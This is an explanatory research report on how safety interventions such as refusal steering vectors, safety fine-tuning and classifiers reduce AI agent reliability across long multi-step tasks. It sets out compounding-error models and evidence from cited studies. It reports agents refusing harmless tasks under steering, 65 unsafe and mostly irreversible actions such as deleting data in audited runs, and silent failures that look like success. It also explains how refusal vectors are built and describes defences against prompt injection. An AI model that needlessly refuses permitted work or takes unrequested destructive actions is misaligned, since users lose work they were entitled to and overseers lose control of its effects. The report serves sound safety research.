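# When internal safety interventions degrade agent reliability across long workflows

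## What a workflow is and what safety interventions change

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, reads the result and chooses again, until it finishes the task or something stops it. A single task can take dozens or hundreds of actions. Developers also modify these models for safety, so that they refuse harmful requests, ignore malicious instructions hidden in a document, or pass dangerous topics to a weaker model. These changes can make a model worse at ordinary work. Because most actions in a long task depend on earlier ones, a small loss on one answer may grow as the task continues, though it may also stay small.

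### A bug fix in forty steps

Suppose a user of an open-source Python library reports that a date function returns the wrong day in some time zones, and an agent has to fix it. The agent first lists the files in the repository. A few steps later it finds the function, and by step 10 it has written a short script that reproduces the error. It edits the code at step 18 and runs the tests. Two fail, and it spends most of the remaining steps working out why. At step 40 it submits a patch, a line-by-line list of changes to the code. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, consists of real bug reports like this one, and hidden tests determine whether a patch counts as a fix.

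One turn of the loop is a step. *HE-SNR* (2026), a paper on training models for SWE-bench, writes a whole run as

$$\tau = (o_1, r_1, a_1, \ldots, r_T, a_T)$$

Here $o_1$ is the bug report, $r_t$ is the model's reasoning at step $t$, and $a_t$ is the action it takes. The computer then returns a new observation $o_{t+1}$, such as a file's contents or an error log. The full sequence is the trajectory. At each step the model normally reads what came before, so a wrong diagnosis from step 12 is still in its input at step 30.

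The model cannot run commands by itself. Software around it, called the scaffold, turns its text into actions and feeds back the results. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, also counts memory and the logic for retries and recovery as part of the scaffold, and reports that the same model completes longer tasks in a better one. The scaffold, in turn, accepts actions only in a fixed format. *SERA* (2026) points out that a model that cannot reliably produce valid tool calls is useless as a coding agent, whatever else it can do. An intervention that slightly disturbs a model's formatting might therefore hardly matter to someone reading its answers in a chat window, but it could cause a scaffold to reject the model's actions.

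The scaffold also enforces a step budget, ending the run after a set number of steps whether or not the agent has finished. *SWE-Next* (2026) set the limit at 40 steps when collecting example runs from expert models. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) allowed 250 steps and two hours per task, and counted runs that went over the time limit as failures.

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a curated subset of SWE-bench, with eight attempts per task and a limit of 100 steps per attempt. The agent solved the task in 68% of runs. It took 61 steps on average and reached the limit in 8% of runs. The median run lasted 58 steps, so a 40-step limit would have cut off at least half of them. An intervention that makes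 an agent take more steps, without making it worse at programming, can therefore still make it fail tasks if the step limit is tight.

### Where the interventions act

At each step, the model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which carry information from one layer of the network to the next. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model runs, without changing its weights, usually by adding a fixed vector that researchers have linked to some behaviour, such as refusing. Unless the developer applies the vector only at selected moments, it affects every step of the bug fix, including the forty or so file listings and test runs that have nothing to do with safety.

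Safety fine-tuning changes the model's weights before the run starts. The developer trains the model further on examples of harmful requests it should refuse or malicious instructions it should ignore. The agent then runs on the altered weights at every step, and neither the user nor the scaffold can turn the change off.

A safety filter is a classifier that reads each exchange and may block it or send it to another model. This report groups filters with internal interventions for two reasons, although a filter does not change the main model's weights or activations. Some filters read the model's activations instead of its text, so they depend on its internal computation. Providers also build filters into the models they serve, so a customer cannot get one without the other.

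The clearest example of this packaging is a pair of models that Anthropic released in June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), they have the same weights. Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners. Fable 5, the public version, has extra classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its outputs, and work on rival frontier models. Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 unless the classifiers trigger. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then takes over, and Fable 5 scores about as well as that model. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 the system card* describes the successors the same way, as one model with classifiers added to the public version. The performance of an agent built on Fable therefore depends partly on the classifiers.

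These filters also check more than the user's request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks on Fable 5 cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory. This matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent retrieves new material at nearly every step. The user in the example asked only about dates, but if the agent opens a security test at step 14 that contains a sample exploit, that file alone could set off the filter.

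### What happens to the run

An intervention can stop a run, let it continue with worse decisions, or let it continue with a different model.

A stop is the easiest of these to see. When a classifier declines a request sent through Anthropic's API, the developer's software receives an ordinary response with "refusal" as the stop reason, not an error. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* adds that this can happen before the model has produced anything or partway through its answer, and that harmless cybersecurity work can also trigger the cybersecurity category. What happens next depends on the scaffold. In Anthropic's hosted agent service, the turn ends and the session goes idle, according to *Handle streaming refusals*. A bug fix stopped by the classifier at step 14 would then stay unfinished until a person or a program restarted it.

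*The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) studied models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection, which means malicious instructions planted in material that an agent reads while it works. When such a model refuses a harmless step or writes a malformed command, the scaffold treats the failure as a recoverable error and prompts the model to try again. Because the weights haven't changed, the model tends to fail in the same way, and the loop continues until the step budget runs out. The log may then record a time-out instead of a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons*, the company's agent software reports a turn limit separately from a refusal, so someone who counts only runs that end in refusal could miss runs that failed because of refusals.

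Worse decisions are harder to detect because the agent still appears to be working at every step. For about two days, Anthropic had a safeguard meant to have this effect. According to the first version of the Fable 5 system card, quoted on the programmer Willison's weblog (2026), the safeguards against frontier-model development would be invisible to the user and would not switch models. They would limit the model's effectiveness through prompt modification, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small set of weights. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected this to affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, the company made the safeguard visible and apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff" in a statement to Wired that Willison reproduced.

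There was a real argument for hiding it. A visible downgrade tells an attacker exactly which requests set off the classifier, and to make up for that the developer has to block a much wider range of requests. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a long review on the forum LessWrong, sets out this reasoning and rejects it, on the grounds that users who cannot tell when a safeguard is active will start to suspect it behind every odd result. I would expect that objection to

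 weigh more heavily in a long workflow, where a developer going through a failed run would have no way to tell a throttled step from an ordinary mistake.

Ordinary mistakes are hard enough to find. Shen and colleagues took 47 failed runs of their agent, which had no added safety intervention, and rebuilt the state of the computer as it stood after various steps. They then restarted the agent from those points, 331 times per run on average, and counted the successes. This gave them an estimate of what they call the prefix value,

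$$V(h_t) = \Pr[\text{success} \mid h_t,\ B - t \text{ steps left}]$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$ and $B$ is the budget. On a failed run the value starts at the agent's usual pass rate for the task and ends at zero, and the drops along the way show where the agent lost it. The researchers also asked four OpenAI models to read each run and mark the first mistake. Of the 162 steps that the models marked, 43 came after the agent's chance of success had already fallen below about 15% for good. Reading the log, in other words, often turns up an error well after the damage.

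The remaining possibility is that the model changes partway through, which developers call a fallback. Anthropic's consumer apps automatically send a flagged request to an Opus model, notify the user, and stay on Opus until the user switches back. Developers who use the programming interface have to opt in to fallbacks. Once a fallback happens, the system sends later requests in that conversation straight to the replacement model for about an hour. A single flag at step 14 can therefore move the rest of the bug fix to the weaker model, including steps with nothing sensitive in them. The replacement may also have less information, because Opus 4.8 cannot read Fable 5.1's stored reasoning and the interface drops it.

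The same classifier can therefore end a run in one product and only slightly weaken it in another, so how often it triggers does not determine how many workflows it ruins.

### Single-turn loss and compounding loss

Researchers use the term *alignment tax* for the capability a model loses when it is made safer. Wiktionary traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then used it for lower scores on tests such as writing a short function, answering questions about a passage and translating from French.

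Each prompt in those tests stands alone. If a modified model does worse on them, it has a single-turn loss: a drop in quality on isolated prompts, with a clean start every time. A compounding loss is one that grows with the length of the task, because later steps depend on earlier ones. To separate the two, take tasks that need $n$ steps, and let $p_0(n)$ be the share that the unmodified agent completes and $p_1(n)$ the share that it completes with the intervention in place. The quantity to watch is

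$$R(n) = \frac{p_1(n)}{p_0(n)}$$

If $R(n)$ stays level as $n$ rises, the intervention eliminates the same fraction of successes on long tasks as on short ones. If $R(n)$ falls because errors carry forward, that fraction grows with task length.

The comparison must include the unmodified agent, because it also fails on long tasks. Chen and colleagues use the term "horizon gap" for the difference between what a model can do in one step and what it can reliably finish over many, and that gap exists without any safety intervention. The length $n$ must also be a property of the task. An intervention that causes retries makes runs longer, so grouping runs by the number of steps they took would mix the intervention's effect with the length that effect is supposed to depend on.

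A single-turn loss doesn't necessarily compound. Steering might make the agent's explanations clumsy without affecting its score, because the hidden tests check only the patch. A filter that rejected 2% of bug reports at the start would lose 2% of tasks whether the repair needed five steps or two hundred. An agent can also recover from a bad edit when the next test run exposes it. Shen and colleagues have some evidence that mistakes don't always hurt the outcome. They tested 95 of the steps that the AI judges had marked as first mistakes, and at 64 of them the agent's measured chance of success did not drop. Two of the judges also found a mistake in eight out of ten runs that had succeeded.

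Some of those labels may have been wrong, and the measurement is coarse. With as few as 16 restarts on either side of a step, a loss of two or three percentage points would be indistinguishable from noise. A mild intervention might cause a loss of about that size at every step. The next question is how much those losses add up to over forty steps.

Conversely, an intervention can look fine on isolated prompts but cause problems in a workflow. Li and Zhao note that defences against prompt injection typically reject more than 90% of attacks in single-turn tests and wrongly refuse fewer than 5% of harmless inputs. Those tests end after one answer, so they don't include a scaffold that triggers retries or a budget that retries can use up.

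## How small losses at each step add up to failed workflows

The simplest way to add up the losses is to suppose that every step has the same chance $p$ of going right, that no step affects another, and that one wrong step ruins the run. An agent then finishes a task of $n$ steps only if all $n$ go right, which happens with probability

$$P(n) = p^n$$

Suppose an agent gets 99.5% of its steps right, and a safety intervention lowers this to 99.0%. Its success rate falls from 95% to 90% on a ten-step task, from 82% to 67% on the forty-step bug fix, and from 60.6% to 36.6% on a 100-step task. A single-turn test with a few hundred questions could easily miss a difference of half a percentage point, yet on the 100-step task that difference eliminates about two-fifths of the agent's successes.

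In this example, the modified agent's success rate divided by the unmodified agent's is $R(n) = (0.990/0.995)^n$, which is about 0.95 at ten steps, 0.82 at forty and 0.60 at a hundred. If the three assumptions held, any loss in step accuracy, however small, would compound.

Setting $p^n$ equal to a target success rate $s$ and solving for $n$ gives the longest task that the agent can finish with that probability:

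$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains in step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes. By the same formula, small losses can greatly shorten them. At 99.5% accuracy per step, an agent has an even chance of finishing a task of about 138 steps. At 99.0%, that length falls to about 69 steps. When $p$ is close to 1, the length is almost inversely proportional to the error rate, so doubling the error rate roughly halves the length. The same half-point loss matters much less for a weaker agent. Going from 90% to 89.5% shortens the even-odds task from 6.6 steps to 6.2. To estimate how much a half-point alignment tax on a benchmark would affect workflows, one therefore needs to know how reliable the agent was to begin with.

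### Tasks of different difficulty

The formula has a counterpart in continuous time. Kwa and colleagues at the evaluation group METR plotted agents' success against the time a human needs for the same task. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), observed that a constant risk of failure per minute of human time explains that data well. An agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task would square the agent's chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

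Ord offered the constant risk partly as a baseline from which to measure deviations, and deviations soon turned up. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes later analyses that fitted a more flexible curve,

$$S(t) = \exp\{-(t/s)^{\kappa}\}$$

where $S(t)$ is the chance of getting through a task of length $t$ and $s$ now sets the time scale. If $\kappa = 1$, the risk is constant, and if $\kappa$ is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. One analysis put $\kappa$ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Ord has since concluded that agents probably don't have a constant half-life after all.

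A comparison across tasks cannot show that an agent becomes safer as it proceeds, because the average risk can fall while the risk on each task stays the same. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 0.2% risk of failure at each step and the other, harder half carry 3%. The average risk at the first step is 1.6%. After fifty steps, most runs on the hard tasks have failed, so hard tasks make up only about a fifth of the surviving runs and the average risk among survivors is 0.7%.

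When a workload mixes easy and hard tasks, extrapolating from an average error rate can also greatly overstate how losses compound. If an intervention doubles the risk on every task in this example, putting the average risk of 1.6% into the formula gives $R(200) = 0.04$, a near-total loss. The actual ratio is 0.67, because by step 200 the hard tasks fail with or without the intervention and nearly all the remaining successes come from easy ones.

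### Mistakes that stay in the input

Variation between tasks makes $p^n$ too pessimistic, while mistakes that make later mistakes more likely have the opposite effect. Sinha and colleagues tested for such mistakes by giving a model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

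The researchers tested open-weight Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and had them answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns, fewer than half of the runs by the best model, Qwen3-32B, were still free of errors. A model that stayed 99% accurate on each turn would have had a better than even chance of making no errors through 68 turns. Accuracy on individual turns was falling as the conversation grew.

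Accuracy might fall because long inputs are harder to handle whatever they contain, or because a model does worse after seeing its own mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was below its starting level, so length explained part of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added more errors. They call this second effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since another error is likely after a history full of them.

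Much larger models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was clean, but they still got worse as the share of planted errors rose. Reasoning prevented this decline, at least on this task. Qwen3 models with thinking mode on kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning traces did not refer back to those answers. Showing models without a thinking mode only the most recent turns also helped. Telling models to check their earlier work gave mixed results. The Gemma3 models improved at first but used up their context window sooner, while the Qwen3 thinking models often failed at the check itself, sometimes by making new arithmetic errors.

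It is unclear how much of this carries over to agents. Capable agents now usually reason before they act, which should weaken self-conditioning. But while a model can recompute a running total from the list of words, a bad edit at step 18 of the bug fix stays on disk however carefully the model reasons at step 19. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household chores) resembled self-conditioning. They looked for cases where an agent kept repeating earlier mistakes, but an agent may do that because it doesn't know what else to try.

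If the effect carries over, an intervention could harm later steps as well as the one it disturbs. A malformed command or needless refusal at step 5 would remain in the history, and retries after a refusal would add more such errors. The planted errors in the experiment were wrong sums, though, and nobody has shown that refusals have the same effect.

### After the first mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 trajectories from real agents. SWE-bench and its variants supplied 565, Terminal-Bench, where an agent works in a command-line terminal, supplied 1,851, and BixBench, a set of biological data analyses, supplied 102. The researchers call the terminal tasks "computer use". The software and terminal agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Coder and Kimi K2, in several scaffolds.

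In those two domains, every step is labeled correct or incorrect. A step counts as incorrect only if the agent committed to a decision that was wrong given the evidence it had at the time and that led away from a solution. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and two working independently agreed fairly well on where it was (a kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

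In software engineering, 3.0% of steps were wrong when the previous step was correct, compared with 40.4% when the previous step was wrong. In terminal work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after an error, so errors at successive steps are probably not independent.

These figures don't prove that one error causes the next. Wrong steps would also cluster if some tasks were much harder than others, and there are signs that this is part of the explanation. Terminal runs averaged 31 steps. If every step had the same 5.3% risk of error, fewer than one in five runs of that length would have had no mistakes, but annotators found none in 55% of the runs. Differences in run length explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

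Labelling rules can also make errors seem to persist. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps from tool-using agents. Once an agent made an error, the labellers counted every later step that depended on it as wrong until the agent corrected it. This rule makes labels more consistent, but it guarantees that errors come in runs. Rahman and colleagues judged each step on the evidence available at that point, which should reduce the problem. The planted-error experiment gives better evidence of causation than the trajectory study, which is more informative about real work, but their findings agree.

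The third assumption behind $p^n$, that one wrong step ruins the run, has less support. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs with a first mistake. In software engineering, annotators marked a mistake in 44% of successful runs, and they could not point to any single mistake in half of the failed runs. Across all three domains, about 43% of failures had no such identifiable mistake. These failures seem to have built up through several weak decisions. A mild intervention that made every decision slightly worse would be expected to do damage in the same way.

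Recovery depended heavily on the kind of work. After a first mistake, software agents solved the task in 72% of runs, compared with 19% for terminal agents. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Tests in a software repository expose errors and confirm repairs, while the terminal tasks provide less feedback. Whether the agent noticed its mistake made almost no difference. Software agents recovered in 76% of cases either way, and terminal agents recovered in 18% of cases when they noticed and 16% when they didn't. The researchers describe the recovery results as directional because the samples were smaller than in the rest of the study.

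If the feedback explanation is right, the same intervention could reduce reliability far less in a repository with good tests than in a terminal session without them. Tests would also help if an intervention made an agent worse at spotting its own errors, because they can catch errors the agent misses, as long as the agent runs them and acts on the results.

Some mistakes cannot be undone. In an audit of the same trajectories, Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, such as deleting data or overwriting files. None were needed for the task, and three-quarters were irreversible. A few occurred in runs that counted as solved.

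### Failures that look like successes

Of the software and terminal runs that failed, 84.1% ended on a step that annotators marked as correct (a chart in the same paper gives 83.5%). The researchers call these failures silent. The agent may have run a sensible final check on the wrong fix, or hit the step limit in the middle of reasonable work. The rate was 70.7% in software engineering and 87.6% in terminal work.

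Silent failures make the harm from an intervention hard to see in logs. A scaffold can retry after an error message, but a silent failure doesn't produce one. Asking another model to read the log helps only a little: the best of six frontier models found the exact first mistake in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. Rahman and colleagues got better results with Scout, a small model they trained to judge steps. When Scout chose among several attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, the success rate rose to 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6.

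A smaller study suggests that agents often have the information they need and don't use it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the larger of its two collections, the error that caused the failure typically entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of all the runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the faulty information. The usual response was a new plan based on the same false belief. Claude annotated the runs without a human check on agreement. The sample contained only failures, so the study cannot show how often agents use such evidence successfully. A plain text search, rather than Claude's annotation, found that a provider's content filter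 had crashed 26 of 58 runs in one part of the collection.

### A two-state illustration

The figures from Rahman and colleagues are enough to build a slightly better model than $p^n$. Let the agent be in one of two states, depending on whether its last step was correct or wrong. Write $a$ for the chance of a wrong step after a correct one, and $b$ for the chance of a wrong step after a wrong one. In the long run, the share $w$ of steps that are wrong must satisfy

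$$w = a(1-w) + bw, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = \frac{a}{a + (1-b)}$$

The term $1-b$ is the chance that a correct step follows a wrong one, a rough measure of self-correction. For software engineering, $a = 0.030$ and $1-b = 0.596$, so the formula gives an error rate of 4.8%. The actual count was 737 wrong steps out of 17,117, or 4.3%. The match is close but doesn't confirm much, because the rates and the count come from the same labels.

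Suppose an intervention changes one of these rates. The changes in the table are invented for illustration. None of the studies discussed so far, or those below on the shape of decline, varied a safety intervention. Rahman and colleagues had a category of mistake that included interruptions by content filters, but none of the 6,967 mistakes they classified fell into it.

| Case | Wrong after a correct step | Wrong after a wrong step | Average length of a run of errors | Long-run share of wrong steps |
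|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software agents as measured | 3.0% | 40.4% | 1.7 steps | 4.8% |
| More new mistakes | 4.0% | 40.4% | 1.7 steps | 6.3% |
| Weaker self-correction | 3.0% | 60% | 2.5 steps | 7.0% |
| Both changes | 4.0% | 60% | 2.5 steps | 9.1% |

An intervention that halves the chance of self-correction does as much damage as one that doubles the rate of new mistakes, because $w$ depends only on the ratio of $a$ to $1-b$. For example, raising the persistence of errors from 40% to about 55% has the same effect as raising the rate of new mistakes from 3% to 4%.

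Single-turn tests would miss the change in self-correction because each question starts from a clean history. They can measure something like $a$ but not $b$. A steered or fine-tuned model could score the same as the original on every isolated prompt and still be worse at recovering from earlier errors. An experimenter could investigate whether any actual intervention has this effect by starting both versions of a model from the same flawed history.

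The two-state model doesn't account for mistakes that persist. In the model, a wrong step has almost no influence five steps later, and the share of wrong steps soon levels off however long the task is. In a real run, a mistake can stay in a file until the end. Rahman and colleagues found that 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run were new and the rest followed from earlier errors. In the last third, only 39% were new.

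Losses compound only if the agent can't recover from some of its mistakes. Software agents failed in 28% of the runs where they made a first mistake. As a rough calculation, if each new mistake is fatal 28% of the time and 3% of steps start one, then about 0.8% of steps ruin the run, and a forty-step task succeeds about 71% of the time. If every mistake were fatal, it would succeed about 30% of the time. If an intervention doubled the fatal share to 56% without changing the rate of new mistakes, success would fall from 71% to 51%. This calculation applies a figure for whole runs to each mistake, so it shows only the direction and rough size of the effect.

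It also shows that $p$ in the original formula should be the chance that a step does not ruin the run, which can be much higher than the chance that the step is correct. Using a single-turn accuracy score instead would make a long workflow look hopeless when it isn't.

### Gradual decline or sudden collapse

If losses simply compound, success should decline along a smooth curve as tasks get longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared several curves against 10,664 trajectories from nine models. The geometric curve, $p^n$, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The other eight had a threshold or cliff, with strong models staying almost perfect up to some length and then failing. The type of task mattered nearly as much as the model. Decline was steepest on a cipher task where one early misapplied edit spoils everything after it. That task is as close as a real test comes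 to the assumption that every mistake is fatal.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, found sudden drops in success to be more common. Their benchmark, HORIZON, takes tasks an agent can already do and lengthens them by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks together. It defines length as the fewest actions an ideal agent would need. The researchers tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on web browsing, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. In all four domains, success held up or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came early in web tasks and later in operating-system and database tasks.

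The clearest numbers come from the robot results, where the GPT-5 models' success rate fell from 92.6% to 40.7%, 25.9% and finally 7.4% as tasks lengthened. If each level had added one more independent task as hard as the first, the fourth figure would have been about 74%. Combining tasks evidently created difficulties that the separate tasks didn't have, such as keeping track of several goals or disturbing one object while moving another.

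The study's design may account for some of the sharpness of the decline. GPT-5-mini had solved the web and operating-system tasks every time at their original length, so its scores started at 100% partly because of how the tasks were selected, and they could only fall. In the robot tasks, the model wrote its whole plan before the simulator carried it out, so it had no chance to correct mistakes. An agent fixing a bug, by contrast, sees the result of every command. The robot figures are therefore better evidence about long tasks without recovery than about how coding agents will perform.

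The survey by Chen and colleagues reviews much more of this kind of evidence and treats independent compounding as a useful null model that nobody has confirmed as a law. One of its main counterexamples is Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business over runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop that it rarely escaped. These collapses showed no clear link to the context window filling up. The survey concludes that runs on long tasks often either go well or go badly off course, and that researchers cannot yet predict which.

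An average success rate could fall by ten points because every task became slightly less likely to succeed, or because one run in ten now fails while the others go as well as before. The average alone doesn't show which happened. In the second case, a developer looking at typical runs would see no effect from the intervention.

Step-level averages can mislead too. Fan and colleagues found that a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved the fewest tasks of their five agents but had a relatively high share of correct steps. It tended to stop early on difficult tasks, before it could make a string of errors. A safety intervention that makes an agent give up sooner could likewise raise its share of correct steps while reducing the number of tasks it finishes.

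When reliability drops sharply beyond a certain task length, the result of a comparison depends heavily on the lengths tested. Suppose an unmodified agent works reliably up to about fifty steps and an intervention reduces that to thirty. Tests on twenty-step tasks would show no difference because both versions would succeed, and tests on hundred-step tasks would show none because both would fail. The difference would appear only on tasks between about thirty and fifty steps long, such as the forty-step bug fix, which the modified agent would fail.

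## Activation steering inside agents

The last section's calculations used hypothetical interventions. Activation steering is a convenient real one to start with because a researcher can switch it on and off without changing the weights or the task.

### Making and applying a steering vector

To make a vector for refusal, a researcher runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. They record the activations at one layer, often at the last token before the answer begins, then average each set and subtract:

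$$v = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Researchers often scale $v$ to a length of one. While the model runs, they add a multiple of it to the activations $h$ at the chosen layer:

$$h' = h + a\,v$$

The number $a$ sets the strength, and a negative $a$ pushes the model away from refusing. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, built refusal vectors this way for five open-weight models. The natural distance between harmful and harmless prompts was about 7 in Mistral-7B and about 18,500 in Gemma 3 27B, so a strength that has a mild effect in one model can have almost none in another.

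The subtraction picks up every average difference between the two sets of prompts, including differences the researcher didn't intend. When Gupta and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the activations, three of the models refused fewer harmful requests, as expected, but Qwen3-14B and Gemma refused more. Qwen3-14B's refusal rate on these requests rose from 78% to 94%. A vector labeled "refusal" may therefore have other effects too.

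### The same push at every step

If $v$ has length one, adding $a\,v$ to an activation raises its component along $v$ by exactly $a$, whether the agent is reading a request to steal passwords or a list of filenames. Many researchers also add the vector at every token position, so a 5,000-token error log is steered at 5,000 positions, and the model then bases its next action on those altered activations.

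Suppose, for simplicity, that the model refuses whenever the component along $v$ exceeds some threshold. Steering then turns a harmless step into a refusal only if that step was already within $a$ of the threshold. A forty-step bug fix has a 96% chance of avoiding any needless refusal if 0.1% of harmless steps are that close, but a 67% chance if 1% are. Real models have no single threshold and agents can recover from a refusal, but the example shows why steering might seem to have no effect on reliability up to some strength and then suddenly reduce it.

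Gupta and colleagues measured how much steering degrades single tool calls. They gave models tools for tasks such as wire transfers and managing patient records, and used fixed rules to detect forbidden calls. At the steering strength that removed nearly all unsafe calls, the share of harmless requests on which Mistral-7B used a tool fell from 51% to 5%, and Llama-3.1-70B's share fell from 93% to 12%.

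At that strength, Mistral's refusals of harmless requests rose only from 3% to 8%, so most of the missing tool calls must have become ordinary text, which a scaffold can't run. Anyone checking this intervention by counting refusals would have missed most of the damage.

Steering at less than half that strength cut Mistral's unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without changing its harmless tool use on this test. The calls it still made on harmful requests were only a little safer, with 56% unsafe compared with 70% before. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the direction mainly controls whether a model acts and has much less effect on how safely it acts.

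### Refusal steering on whole web tasks

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models for web navigation, steered them toward refusal, and scored them on WebDojo, a benchmark of harmful and harmless web tasks. They took the steering vector from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to separate harmful instructions from harmless ones. They added the vector at five layers and reduced its strength by a fifth at each generation step, which concentrated the steering at the start.

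The table gives the results for the agent built on Llama-3.1-8B. The percentages correspond to 49 harmless tasks.

| Steering strength | Harmless tasks completed | Harmless tasks refused | Harmful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.5% | 0% | 63.3% |
| 10 | 51.0% | 0% | 34.7% |
| 15 | 69.4% | 0% | 53.1% |
| 20 | 0% | 98.0% | 0% |
| 25 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 30 | 6.1% | 81.6% | 4.1% |

As steering strength rose from 15 to 20, the agent went from refusing no harmless tasks to refusing almost all of them, and it completed none at strength 20. In one example at that strength, the agent was asked to buy bananas. It said it would not search for them, then clicked on the fresh fruit category.

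At strength 10, the agent refused no harmless tasks but completed 11 fewer than it did without steering. Some of that drop may be chance, since most of it disappeared at strength 15. But an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar drop at the only strength reported for it. It completed 63% of harmless tasks, down from 76%, again without refusing any, while its completion of harmful tasks fell from 57% to 27%. Both agents evidently failed harmless tasks for reasons other than refusal.

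Hahm and colleagues judged steering impractical because it caused needless refusals. Their experiment is useful for studying compounding because it scores whole tasks and compares the results with those of an unsteered agent. But it gives only one success rate for each setting, with no breakdown by task length. It shows that refusal steering can ruin an agent's work on harmless tasks, but not whether the loss grows with the number of steps.

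### Corrections that break correct decisions

An improved average score can also hide harm from steering. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) tracked individual decisions to see where steering moved them. Their auditing method, SAKIKO, examines the moment before a tool call, when a model can call the tool, ask the user for missing information, answer directly or decline. Steering a model away from one wrong choice can move it to either of the other two wrong choices instead of the right one.

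The researchers built a separate steering vector for each common type of mistake, such as calling a tool when the model should have declined. A small classifier reads the model's activations and triggers a vector only when it detects the matching mistake. This makes the method more selective than adding one vector to every input.

They tested seven models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters, mainly on When2Call, a benchmark of these four-way decisions. On Phi-3.5-mini, the classifier fired on 200 wrong decisions and 93 correct ones:

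| Decision before steering | Result of steering | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Became correct | 107 |
| Wrong | Changed to a different wrong decision | 46 |
| Wrong | Stayed the same | 47 |
| Correct | Stayed correct | 41 |
| Correct | Became wrong | 52 |

The net gain of 55 decisions (107 − 52) raised the number of correct decisions on the test set from 264 to 319, even though steering broke more than half of the correct decisions it was applied to. In the paper's example of a broken decision, a user has supplied everything needed for a flight search and the model is about to run it, but after steering, the model asks for more information instead. In an unattended workflow, a needless question could leave the agent waiting for a person to reply.

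Whether steering is worthwhile depends on how accurate the agent already is. Steering fixed 53.5% of the wrong decisions it touched and broke 55.9% of the correct ones. If those rates held elsewhere, steering would help only when fewer than about 49% of the touched decisions were already correct. On Phi-3.5-mini, 32% were. For an agent that was right on 95% of the touched decisions, steering would cut accuracy on them to about 45%. Raising the classifier's confidence threshold to 0.9 didn't solve the problem, because steering still broke more than half of the correct decisions it touched.

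Other models did better. Qwen2.5-7B had 92 corrections and 13 regressions, a net gain of 79. Random vectors of the same size also helped, with an average gain of 25 and a maximum of 50, so part of the improvement may have come from disturbing a model that was often wrong. On Phi-3.5-mini, a random vector gained 14, a vector at the wrong layer gained 3, and a vector for the wrong type of mistake lost 17.

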